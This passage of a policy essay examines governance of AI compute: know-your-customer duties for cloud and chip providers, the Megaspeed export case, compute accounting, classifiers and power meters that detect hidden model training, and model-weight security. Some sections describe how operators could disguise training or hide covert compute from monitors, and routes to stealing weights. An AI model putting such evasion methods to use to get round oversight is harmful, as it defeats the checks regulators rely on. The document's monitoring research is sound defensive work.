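Comments closed on 29 April 2024, and the rule does not seem to have advanced since. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, a tracker entry, records no later step, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026) lists no final version among its announcements from July 2025 to November 2026. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the instruction to require reports on AI training. He did not revoke his own 2021 order, so the department could still finish the part of the rule on identity checks.

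The House of Representatives has taken a different route by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department control remote use of restricted chips much as it controls exports. In June 2026, lawmakers were still describing remote access as a loophole, and two of them, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, introduced the Cloud Security Act, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). The bill would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department but would not require them to. Voluntary reporting has some value if the customer cannot sue the company for it, but a provider with a profitable customer could choose not to report.

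The closest thing to a know-your-customer (KYC) duty in force is the November 2026 export rule, which requires chip suppliers and foreign data centres to find out whether large customers have a parent company in China or another embargoed country. No equivalent rule covers American customers, or dangerous customers from other countries that aren't embargoed.

### What banks have learned

In 2022, financial companies spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in the United States and $274.1 billion worldwide. Egan and Heim take these figures from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance tools and so has some interest in a high estimate. The 2024 federal budget gave $229 million to FinCEN, the Treasury office that enforces the American rules. Even if the American estimate is double the true figure, banks spend far more on the checks than the government spends on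 supervising the banks.

In 2011 the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seize well under 1% of the criminal proceeds laundered through the financial system, probably about 0.2%. That figure is old, and it doesn't count the criminals deterred by the checks or the convictions that relied on bank records. But even if the true rate were ten times higher, launderers would still keep about 98% of the money.

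Customer checks also burden lawful customers. A bank that faces a large fine for one bad account and earns little from each good one may find it cheaper to close every account of a certain kind, a practice known as de-risking. When the US Government Accountability Office surveyed banks near the Mexican border for a 2018 report, it estimated that about 80% had limited or refused accounts for customers in categories considered high-risk for money laundering, because those customers attracted closer scrutiny from regulators. Many of these customers are ordinary businesses that handle a lot of cash.

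Customer checks should be cheaper and more effective for compute than for banking. A bank has to find a few criminals among millions of customers whose transactions look much alike. A provider of frontier compute has perhaps a few dozen customers above a high threshold, and could send someone to visit each of them. But the people trying to evade these checks may have a government behind them, with enough money for good lawyers and several layers of companies.

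De-risking could do more harm in compute than in banking. Egan and Heim's possible warning signs include directors with current ties to research institutions in a country of concern, and large flows of data to or from such a country. Many honest start-ups with Chinese founders would match at least one. A cash business that loses its bank account can apply to thousands of other American banks, but if only five compute providers were approved, a start-up that all five considered too risky would have no other provider to try.

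### Would fewer providers do it better?

Some bank customers split cash transactions into smaller amounts to avoid the reports required above $10,000, a crime US law calls structuring. Compute customers could similarly split their use across providers. If *n* providers each apply a threshold *T* and don't share records, a customer can use almost *n* × *T* in total without triggering a check. Reducing the number of providers from 50 to five would lower that total from nearly 50 times the threshold to nearly five times.

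This is the best argument for a short list, but shell companies weaken it. A customer who also sets up *k* shell companies, and has each one rent from every provider, can use almost *n* × *k* × *T*. Cutting the number of providers from 50 to five reduces the total tenfold, but registering ten shell companies restores it. A short list therefore helps only if each provider is good at finding beneficial owners. The formula overstates the danger for frontier training, which is harder to split than money, but it is closer to the truth for inference.

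Providers could get much of the same benefit by sharing records. Egan and Heim point to private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find which customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists. They warn that American competition law may restrict such exchanges between rivals, but note that the US authorities have said properly designed sharing of cyber threat information is unlikely to raise competition concerns. With a similar assurance for KYC, 50 providers could detect a customer who had split an order among them under one name about as well as five could. Each provider would still need staff who can trace a company through several countries, which Microsoft can afford more easily than a small neocloud can. A neocloud could hire an outside screening firm, as small banks do, but it would pay more per customer.

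Dependence on large customers is an argument against a short list of providers. A bank with a million accounts loses little by closing one, but a compliance officer at Google who reported doubts about Anthropic would put a lot of revenue at risk. With fewer providers, each would rely, on average, on a larger share of the same few developers.

The damage is limited, however, because a KYC check adds least when the customer is that large. Google already knows who runs Anthropic, for example. Checks are more useful when an obscure company with no website wants 10,000 chips. A hyperscaler can afford to lose that customer, while a neocloud may find it harder to turn the customer away, which is a point in favour of the larger companies.

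Penalties may matter more than the number of providers. Egan and Heim recount that American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules for banks between 1972 and 1985, and that few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, both reporting and attempts at evasion rose sharply across the industry. The Bureau of Industry and Security is willing to fine large companies over exports. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the goods, for shipping equipment through South Korea to a blacklisted Chinese company. Until November 2026, though, a provider faced no comparable penalty for merely failing to ask who was renting its chips.

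### Megaspeed and the hidden owner

Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, is the most important test so far of whether a supplier can find out who is behind a customer. It imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to press reports cited by C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks. C4ADS found a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China, but it does not claim that they do.

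The Thai news site Thairath Online traces Megaspeed's ownership back to 7Road, a Chinese company. About five months after the US first restricted chip sales to China, 7Road sold Megaspeed, then its Singapore subsidiary, to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Megaspeed's founder, Huang Le. In November 2023 that company sold Megaspeed to a Singaporean shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean. Four days later Megaspeed became an official Nvidia cloud partner. It is also unclear what kind of company 7Road is. Thairath Online describes it as a gaming company, while the senator called it a cloud company owned by the Chinese government in a letter published by the Office of Senator Cotton (2025).

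Megaspeed could have passed a KYC check that followed the form closely at the end of 2023. It was validly registered in a friendly country, its owner on paper was a citizen of that country, and it was on no blacklist. The warning signs were in details that a form tends to leave out. Control of the company had changed hands days before the partnership, and its imports over the four years came to about 800 times the $5.7 million in cash it held at the end of 2023. Data-centre companies often buy chips with borrowed money, so a small cash balance doesn't prove wrongdoing, but the money had to come from somewhere. Egan and Heim list an unclear source of funding among their possible warning signs, and suggest that a customer who can't explain it should lose access. Asking Megaspeed about its funding would have revealed more than checking the name of its shareholder.

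Some of Megaspeed's affiliates would have been easier to catch, because looking up their officer's home address could have shown that it needed explaining. EconoTimes' *Megaspeed Filings List Australian Newsagent as Kai Kang’s Home Address* (2026) reports a Reuters finding that the only officer of the American and Australian affiliates, a 29-year-old, had listed a shop in a small Australian town as his home.

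The official response was slow. American authorities opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List 17 months later. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the notice cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any took place.

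Nobody has yet proved the suspicion. The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that Singapore's prime minister said his country was still looking into the company but had found no basis for prosecuting its former chief executive, Alice Huang. Megaspeed says it obeys export controls. It has hired an American law firm to count its chips and verify its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A count could show whether the chips are where they should be, but not who has been using them remotely.

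The case both weakens and supports the argument for concentration. Nvidia dominates its market more than any cloud company dominates cloud computing, yet it still accepted Megaspeed as a partner, so having one dominant supplier did not lead to a careful check. But when officials finally approached Nvidia, its decision alone stopped direct sales within about a month. If there had been 50 chip suppliers, Megaspeed might have found another.

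The rule proposed in 2024 would probably not have helped, because it covered American providers and foreign resellers of their services, and Megaspeed bought its own chips. To cover a company like that, a KYC duty has to apply to whoever operates the data centre, in the country where it stands, or be attached to the chips, as it is in the November 2026 rule.

### When the customer is the company itself

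Google DeepMind is probably the largest single user of Google's chips. It has no hidden owner, and screening it against a sanctions list would be pointless. The parts of a know-your-customer (KYC) check that still matter are asking what the compute is for, monitoring its use and reporting suspicions. All three depend on Google's staff being willing to question a project that their own chief executive has approved, and perhaps to report it to the government.

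Egan and Heim noticed the problem and called for more research. They wrote that it could be desirable for large technology companies to monitor and record their internal use in line with the scheme, but thought the US government would probably need new legal authority for this, because the 2021 order dealt with companies that open accounts for customers. The 2024 proposal would not have covered a case like Meta's, where an American company's laboratory trains on the company's own chips.

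People outside the company could do some of the checking. Whenever a training run crossed the threshold, Google could send its record straight to a regulator, so that no employee would have to decide whether the run looked suspicious. An outside auditor could compare the record with the electricity the data centre used. Egan and Heim also suggest paying employees who report violations, as the US does in banking. These rewards would be especially useful for in-house projects, since there may be nobody outside the company who knows enough to complain.

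Exempting internal use would also be unfair to developers that rent their compute. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to explain their largest projects to a supplier, while DeepMind and Meta would not. Any developer that disliked the checks would also have one more reason to buy its own chips.

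## Measuring what a customer runs

Even after a provider has identified a customer, it needs evidence of what the customer does with the chips. Cloud companies don't normally look at customers' code or data, except with permission, when legally required or to keep the machines working. The evidence therefore has to come from bills, electricity use, network traffic and how busy the chips are.

US export rules already depend on this kind of evidence. The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips (Federal Register, 2026) requires licence applicants to state that the data centre receiving the chips will manage and limit its cloud customers' computing, including training and inference. This condition, like the exemption for recommender systems in the November 2026 rule, is hard to apply unless the operator can tell one kind of job from another.

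### What a provider can see without reading code

Heim and colleagues interviewed six cloud companies between October 2023 and February 2024 and learned that providers often already collect such information to improve their services. The table summarises their account of what each kind of record offers.

| Information | What it helps to estimate | Do providers have it? | Can a customer distort it? |
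|---|---|---|---|
| Chips assigned and hours used | Amount of compute, and roughly the type of job | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power draw and traffic between machines | Amount of compute and type of job | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Amount of compute and type of job | Some do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
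| Code, data and training settings | Amount, type and finer details | No, by design | Not applicable without access |

A bill might show that a customer had 10,000 accelerators for a month, but not whether they all worked on one job. A provider can tell from the network layout whether that was possible, and from the traffic between the chips whether it probably happened. In a large training run, the chips exchange results in regular patterns, stay about equally busy for long periods, and send little to the internet. A chatbot service has far more internet traffic, and its load tends to rise and fall with demand.

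### Counting operations

Compute accounting turns these records into an estimate of how many calculations a customer has performed:

*C* = *N* × *P* × *u* × *t*

Here *N* is the number of chips, *P* is the peak speed of each chip in operations per second, *u* is utilisation (the fraction of peak speed that the job achieves), and *t* is the time in seconds. The provider knows *N* and *t* from its bills and *P* from the chip's specifications. It has to assume *u* or estimate it from counters on the chips.

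President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations. An H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second on "dense" calculations, which don't skip zeros. At 34% utilisation, it would perform about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days (7.776 million seconds), so reaching 10²⁶ in that time would take about 38,000 chips.

Heim and colleagues put the number at around 60,000 for the same chip, period and utilisation. They don't state a peak speed, but their figure implies about 630 trillion operations a second, well below the H100's dense 16-bit speed of 989 trillion. At that 16-bit speed, utilisation would have to be about 22% to give 60,000 chips. At the H100's 8-bit speed, which is twice as high, about 19,000 chips would be enough at the original utilisation. A regulator converting a threshold into a number of chips therefore has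 to specify the number format and the utilisation, or two honest providers could reach answers that differ by a factor of three.

The same assumptions affect how long a provider has to act. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could match GPT-4's training compute in just under 12 days at peak 8-bit speed, but would take about 69 days at 16-bit speed and 34% utilisation. A cautious provider would still assume peak speed, because that gives an upper limit on the compute a customer could have used. If the customer's total is below the threshold even at peak speed, no single job on that provider's chips can have crossed it. A total above the threshold doesn't prove that any one job crossed it, since the customer may have run a hundred unrelated jobs.

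Power readings are a poor substitute for billing records because an operation does not use a fixed amount of energy. The amount depends on the number format, the chip's voltage, and even the values that the chip multiplies. An operator could run its declared work efficiently and use the saved energy for hidden work, and the total would still look plausible for the declared work alone. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured how much energy use per operation varies on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, even a perfect power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of everything the machine could do in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work might use a simpler format that the chip processes faster.

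That worst case combines the most favourable value of each range, and there may be no real schedule that achieves it. But Kimpson and colleagues also found a schedule that hid at least 41%. Additional powers, such as re-running the declared work under the conditions the inspector observed, could lower the limit to 5.9%. This weakness matters little when Amazon measures a customer, since Amazon knows how many chips it rented out. It matters more when an outside inspector has to check Amazon, or the work Google does for its own laboratory.

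### Two thresholds for different customers

TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H100 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832 (its 8-bit speed gives the same result). The 12 million TPP threshold in the November 2026 export rule therefore equals about 760 H100s.

At 16-bit speed and 34% utilisation, a cluster of that size would need over 12 years to perform 10²⁶ operations and would complete about a fiftieth of them in 90 days. Even at 8-bit speed, it would need about six years. The 38,000 chips that could finish in 90 days have a combined score of about 600 million TPP, 50 times the export threshold.

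The two thresholds cover different customers because the export threshold measures computing capacity and the training threshold measures computation performed. A company with a Chinese parent can cross the export threshold on the day it gets access to the chips, even if it only wants to adapt an existing model or serve one to users. The training threshold applies to developers of any nationality, but only after an enormous amount of computation. Neither threshold can replace the other, and a provider that built its monitoring around 10²⁶ operations would miss almost everyone the export rule covers.

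Biden's order also set a capacity threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second for clusters with fast networking. This equals about 101,000 H100s at dense 16-bit speed, over 130 times the size of the smallest cluster the export rule covers. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers track both operations per second and total operations. A customer who switches providers partway through a job may stay under the limit on total operations at both, but the providers would still notice the size of the cluster.

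Even TPP figures need care, because a limit can apply to each chip rather than to a whole cluster. The January 2026 rule uses a per-chip ceiling of 21,000 TPP to decide which chips can get case-by-case review for export to China. A single H100 falls below it, and so does every chip in a cluster of 100,000 H100s.

Training thresholds also leave out inference. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, or about 3,800 H100s running for 90 days by the same calculation. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that neither the EU threshold nor Biden's revoked one imposed any duty on running the finished model. Yet developers can get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) cites DeepSeek-V3.2,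 which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by producing 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens (pieces of text). The cloud provider bills for that extra computing, so it could measure it, but the law doesn't require it to report the figure.

### Telling training from inference

The total amount of compute a customer used does not show whether the customer trained one large model, trained many small ones or answered users' questions. Workload classification tries to distinguish these cases. In the simplest version, the provider looks only at the customer's order. In 2024, a customer who wanted tens of thousands of accelerators on a fast network was probably planning a large training run. For more precision, the provider can train a classifier, a program that sorts jobs by type, on measurements from jobs whose type it already knows.

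An early test of this approach used data on over 3,000 jobs from the MIT Supercloud, a university computing cluster, and classifiers reached 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues describe the task as distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures, while *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes it as identifying AI training. Ansari takes the figure from Heim and colleagues, so their description is more reliable. The difference matters because a classifier that can tell an image model from a language model may not be able to tell training from inference.

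Heim and colleagues doubted that such results would carry over to commercial clouds. Researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, with more uniform software and data than real customers use. They had also used only a few types and sizes of machine. An error rate of 5% could also be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent company to a regulator. In April 2026, Ansari noted that nobody had yet systematically tested classifiers against customers who disguise their work, or published a false-positive rate for detecting training from power use.

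Researchers filled both gaps within months. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine standard readings from Nvidia chips every second, including power, temperature and memory use. Over 1,404 runs on nine kinds of GPU, their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. When they tested it on a kind of GPU left out of its training data, it was more than 99% accurate on undisguised jobs.

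Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds disguising training jobs and improving the classifier in response. An attacker who had studied the classifier's inner workings could lower its detection rate for unfamiliar disguises to between 43% and 87%. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of disguises that spread training over several GPUs. That is encouraging because frontier training always uses many chips, but the largest machine in the study had eight GPUs, far fewer than the tens of thousands in a frontier cluster.

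These readings are only useful if the customer can't falsify them. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer controls its own programs but not the underlying system. That assumption is reasonable for a small customer on a shared machine, but less so for a large developer that rents whole machines and installs its own operating system. It fails when the operator itself is under suspicion, as when a regulator wants to check what Google runs for DeepMind.

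An inspector could avoid relying on the operator's software by attaching a sensor to the power cables. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, did this with one Nvidia H200. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on AI models it had not seen. Training stood out mainly because of the step in which the computer adjusts the model's weights. Training could be partly hidden, but the four disguises they tried slowed it by between 28% and 69%.

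Another option is to check whether customers are running what they declared. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current that one H200 drew during permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. This method needs no examples of cheating, which is useful because cheaters can invent new techniques. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

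The method depends on an honest and complete recording. If the inspector forgets to record some permitted work, the system may raise alarms constantly, which will alert the inspector to a problem. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the system can learn to accept training and raise no alarm when it happens later. A large cluster could also produce many false alarms. At the rate Kimpson measured for each chip, 10,000 chips would produce over 1,100 an hour, though combining readings from many chips should reduce that number.

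A single power meter for the whole building would avoid thousands of separate alarms. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, look for a cycle typical of training, in which chips calculate and then pause to exchange results about once a second. In simulations, they detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise hid training in 73% of five-minute periods, but the detector still caught 87% of runs disguised this way within a day. In a small-scale test, that disguise required 93% more compute to reach the same result.

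The main weakness is that Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre. Some legitimate work, such as processing large batches of text with a finished model, may have a similar rhythm. Batteries that smooth a building's power demand could hide the rhythm even if the operator installed them only to protect the electricity grid. An inspector could respond by placing a meter between the batteries and the chips.

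### Why most flags can still be wrong

Suppose 1,000 large customers rent compute and 10 of them are secretly breaking a rule. A classifier that is 95% accurate in both directions flags 9.5 of the 10 violators on average, but it also flags 5% of the 990 honest customers, or 49.5. Only 9.5 of the 59 flags are right, about one in six. In general, if a fraction *p* of customers are violators, and the classifier flags a fraction *s* of violators and *f* of honest customers, the share of correct flags is

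*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

With Rahman and Tajdari's rates, the share of flags that are correct rises to about one in four. To make half of the flags correct, a classifier that catches 95% of violators would need a false-positive rate just under 1%. The example is also optimistic because it assumes the classifier can recognise a violation. The classifier recognises training, which is usually legal, so the provider still has to compare the result with what the customer declared or with a licence.

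Whether this is a serious problem depends on what the provider does after flagging a customer. If an engineer calls the customer to ask for an explanation, 59 calls among 1,000 large customers is manageable. If the provider automatically suspends the account or reports the customer to the government, it harms about 50 honest companies to catch nine or ten dishonest ones. Heim and colleagues suggest a follow-up investigation when the classification is uncertain.

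A second test helps if it makes different mistakes. With another independent test of the same accuracy, about nine violators and two or three honest customers would fail both, so nearly 80% of the remaining flags would be right. The calculation is wrong if both tests react to the same thing. For example, when a company processes text in large batches, its chip readings and power use might both resemble those of model training. Asking the company for its records would be a better second test.

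### What stays hidden

Even a perfect classifier would not reveal a model's purpose, its training data or the results of its safety tests. Confidential computing could let a customer prove some of these things without disclosing its secrets. It uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip whose contents the data centre's owner can't read. To prove that it ran an agreed safety test, the customer would load the model and the test into this area. The chip would calculate a digital fingerprint of the software and sign it with a key the manufacturer had built in. A regulator could check the signature, compare the fingerprint with that of the agreed test, and receive the score without seeing the model's weights.

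Nvidia's H100 already has such a sealed environment, as do data-centre processors from AMD and Intel. As of 2024, though, nobody had fully validated these methods for checking compliance with AI rules in commercial use. Some limits will also remain even with better engineering. A proof that one model passed a test doesn't show that the developer released the same model, unless the chips that serve users produce fingerprints too. A customer can prove what it ran in the sealed environment, but it can't prove that it ran nothing else in another company's data centre.

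Confidential computing would also make a regulator depend less on the cloud company and more on the chipmaker, in a market that Nvidia dominates. The signature comes from the chip, so a small neocloud could supply proof as good as Microsoft's. Checks built into chips could go further, for example by counting operations directly, but they would need new hardware.

### Privacy

For a training run, the main privacy concern is trade secrets. Records of a developer's computing could show a competitor how large its next model is and when it will be ready. This is a particular worry for Anthropic, which rents computing from Google, a competitor. But a training run usually belongs to one company, which can negotiate over what its supplier records.

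Inference involves the model's users, who may have no contract with the company that owns the chips. Ansari argues in *Beyond Training* that monitoring individual queries directly affects users' privacy, unlike monitoring training runs. Checking customers is also harder if, as Ansari expects, providers face huge numbers of small requests, many of them from other programs. A provider can measure how much inference a customer runs without reading any queries. But it would probably have to read them to find out whether someone is using a model to plan a cyberattack, so getting the most useful information would also intrude most on privacy.

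Measurements that seem harmless can reveal more than intended. Rahman and Tajdari's once-a-second readings contain no code, weights or training data. But Gargiulo and Kulp cite other teams that used physical measurements to recover the design and weights of AI models, and even to reconstruct users' text. Gargiulo and Kulp's own sensor took 10 million readings a second, although the signals that identified AI work were mostly at much lower frequencies. The simulated building meter needed only two readings a second. An inspector who only wants to know whether training is taking place should therefore use the slowest meter that can detect it.

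European privacy law limits how providers can reuse the data they already have. A company that collected personal data to fix its machines may need a new legal basis to use it to police customers. European courts have also struck down two successive arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, which complicates a scheme built on American providers. Heim and colleagues cite US surveillance orders to Microsoft in 2022 that covered at least 42,000 accounts. A foreign government might reasonably fear that compute monitoring would add to such requests.

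They suggest that providers could report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. For customers in an allied country, the provider could report to that country's government instead of the US government. Both measures would limit the flow of data, but the first would leave more to the judgement of providers that may compete with their customers.

### Fewer providers or pooled records?

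*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) says that splitting a training run between providers is becoming more feasible because newer methods exchange data less often, and that providers will find this hard to detect unless they share information. Heim and colleagues were more optimistic in 2024. They reasoned that if a threshold is just above the compute used for current models, and the next generation needs ten times as much, a developer would need more than ten large providers to stay below the threshold at each one. That reasoning is weaker if a customer wants to exceed the threshold only slightly, or if the threshold falls far below the compute used for frontier models.

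Measuring what a customer runs is easier with a short list of providers. A company that hosts a whole job can measure the traffic between its chips in detail. If two companies each hosted half, they would have to compare the timing of their records, some of which would be commercially sensitive.

For compute accounting, however, pooling providers' records works nearly as well. A neutral body could add up each large customer's use across providers if it knew only the customer's identity, the type and number of chips, and the hours of use. The encrypted matching that Egan and Heim suggest could protect other customers' details. A pool could also cover chips that a short list of providers would miss, because it could include dozens of neoclouds as well as the five hyperscalers. A cloud company should probably not run the pool, since it would learn who was planning the industry's largest training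 runs.

Small providers could share classifiers too. Rahman and Tajdari published theirs, and its accuracy on unfamiliar GPUs suggests that a neocloud might be able to use it instead of building its own. The neocloud would still have to test the classifier on its own clusters and investigate what it flags. That extra work is a reason for small providers to share staff as well as tools, and only a weak reason to exclude them. Pooling records is the better first step, as long as providers are required to take part. If participation were voluntary, a customer with something to hide would know to avoid the providers that take part.

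## Protecting model weights from theft

A provider's records can show that a customer trained a powerful model, but they don't stop a thief from copying its weights. The fourth premise in the case for trusted providers is that they would protect model weights better than the alternatives would.

Weight security means preventing anyone without permission from copying a model's weights. It is narrower than the security of a whole AI system, which also includes keeping the service running and stopping people from tampering with the model. It matters only for closed models, because published weights are already available to copy.

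A developer can't undo a theft of model weights, because the thief can pass on further copies. The developer may not notice the theft, since the original stays in place. Closing an account cuts off a customer's access to a model, but it doesn't stop someone who has their own copy of the weights.

Stolen weights also cost far less to use than they did to make. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief could also remove the model's safeguards and redistribute the model, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026).

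RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which mentions theft and leakage separately, lists no confirmed public case of theft up to December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because the most capable intruders usually stay hidden for years.

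### RAND's five levels

RAND's researchers interviewed more than 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, including guessing passwords, bribing employees and breaking into buildings. They then defined five security levels based on the kind of attacker each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures RAND expects |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, ordinary cloud data centres |
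| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, guarded buildings, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Software that makes weights hard to copy, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in most of their standard operations | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | Storage cut off from outside networks, eight independent layers |

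Each level includes all the measures below it. The top two differ partly in that SL4 should stop operations that the leading states can mount more than 100 times a year, whereas SL5 is meant for the handful they care about most. A strong defence against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a weak defence against another, so excellent network security does little to protect the weights if a guard accepts bribes.

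In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from May 2026, is a first draft of requirements for AI data centres, and IFP, an American think tank, has proposed a national sprint to reach the level. RAND's experts largely agreed about the bottom two levels but not the top two. Some thought SL3 was enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The upper levels are therefore informed guesses, and RAND did not intend any of the levels as a formal standard.

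A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, which helps defenders. If hardware limits a connection to one megabyte a second, copying a two-terabyte model through it takes about 23 days, which gives staff time to notice. RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits would interfere with legitimate use.

### What the leading laboratories have achieved

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes stricter protections, called ASL-3, that the company first applied to Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 belongs to Anthropic's own scale and is different from RAND's SL3, despite the similar name.

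On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews had rated both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 (relayed in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems.

The objection matters for whether Anthropic meets SL3, but it doesn't affect the larger point. In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic had described state hackers with new attack methods, and sophisticated insiders, as "out of scope" for its safeguards. It said that neither its own security nor any other frontier developer's was good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4.

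Less is public about the cloud companies' security, and none of the large ones seems to have announced which RAND level its data centres meet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and says that securing buildings and hardware supply chains would probably take years.

That delay makes some developers' promises look weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company that will adopt measures based on RAND's advice "if and when" it sees evidence that its models have dangerous abilities. By then it may be too late to start the measures that take a long time. Companies can also revise their promises. Anthropic once committed to pausing development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's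 RSP v3.0* that the company has since argued that some of its old commitments make sense only under certain conditions. A legally binding approval rule would at least take that decision away from the company.

### Who guards what

The provider controls the buildings, the hardware, the staff who maintain them, and the systems that determine who can log in to which machine. The developer controls its own accounts and code, and chooses which of its employees and contractors can work with the weights.

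A thief can steal model weights by getting past either the developer or the cloud provider. Suppose that in a given year a thief has a 10% chance of succeeding through the developer and, independently, a 5% chance of succeeding through the provider. The chance of losing the weights is 1 − 0.90 × 0.95, or 14.5%. Moving to a much safer provider, with a 2% chance of breach, lowers it to 11.8%. This is a reduction of less than a fifth, because most of the risk came from the developer.

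Security on the developers' side seems to need work. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, says that laboratories sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, which falls short even of SL2. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's report, says that internal monitoring didn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters.

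Contractors can also be a security risk. In 2026 a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get unauthorised access to its models, including one of the most capable, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This route stayed open for several weeks. The contractors took no weights, but a more secure data centre would not have kept them out.

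It also would not stop distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of another company's model. In September 2026, three US security agencies warned that Chinese companies were distilling American frontier models (Townsend, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, 2026). The agencies accused six companies of copying abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). The resulting model may be worse than the original, but a company can make it without access to the original's weights. The main defence is for developers to monitor their own user accounts.

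Research know-how is also hard to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that an employee can give away a valuable method in a brief conversation. A secure data centre protects weights better than any other part of a laboratory's work.

*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a developer's weights are at most as safe as its compute provider. Its author reads Anthropic's policy as promising protection against corporate spies, including any at the companies that host its weights, and doubts that Anthropic could stop them. The author interprets Anthropic's position as treating the provider's executives as "sophisticated insiders", whom the promise doesn't cover.

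The author calls that definition a stretch. Whichever reading is right, the gap matters for a scheme that would have a competitor such as Google hold more model weights. Confidential computing could narrow the gap.

### The case for large providers

Supporters of a short list can point to economies of scale, easier certification and fewer copies of the weights.

Security has economies of scale because many of its costs don't depend on the number of chips. A provider needs specialists on call at all hours whether it has one building or 50. RAND says that small organisations gain a range of protections just by using a modern cloud platform, and that at the lowest security level they are better off buying security products than developing their own.

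But the advantage of being larger shrinks quickly as a company grows. Suppose a strong security programme costs $100 million a year regardless of the company's size. Google, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, would pay $20 a year for each. CoreWeave, with about 800,000, would pay $125, still little compared with the price of an accelerator. A neocloud with 10,000 would pay $10,000 for each and probably couldn't afford the programme. At this hypothetical cost, economies of scale justify a minimum size for companies that hold frontier weights, but not one that excludes CoreWeave.

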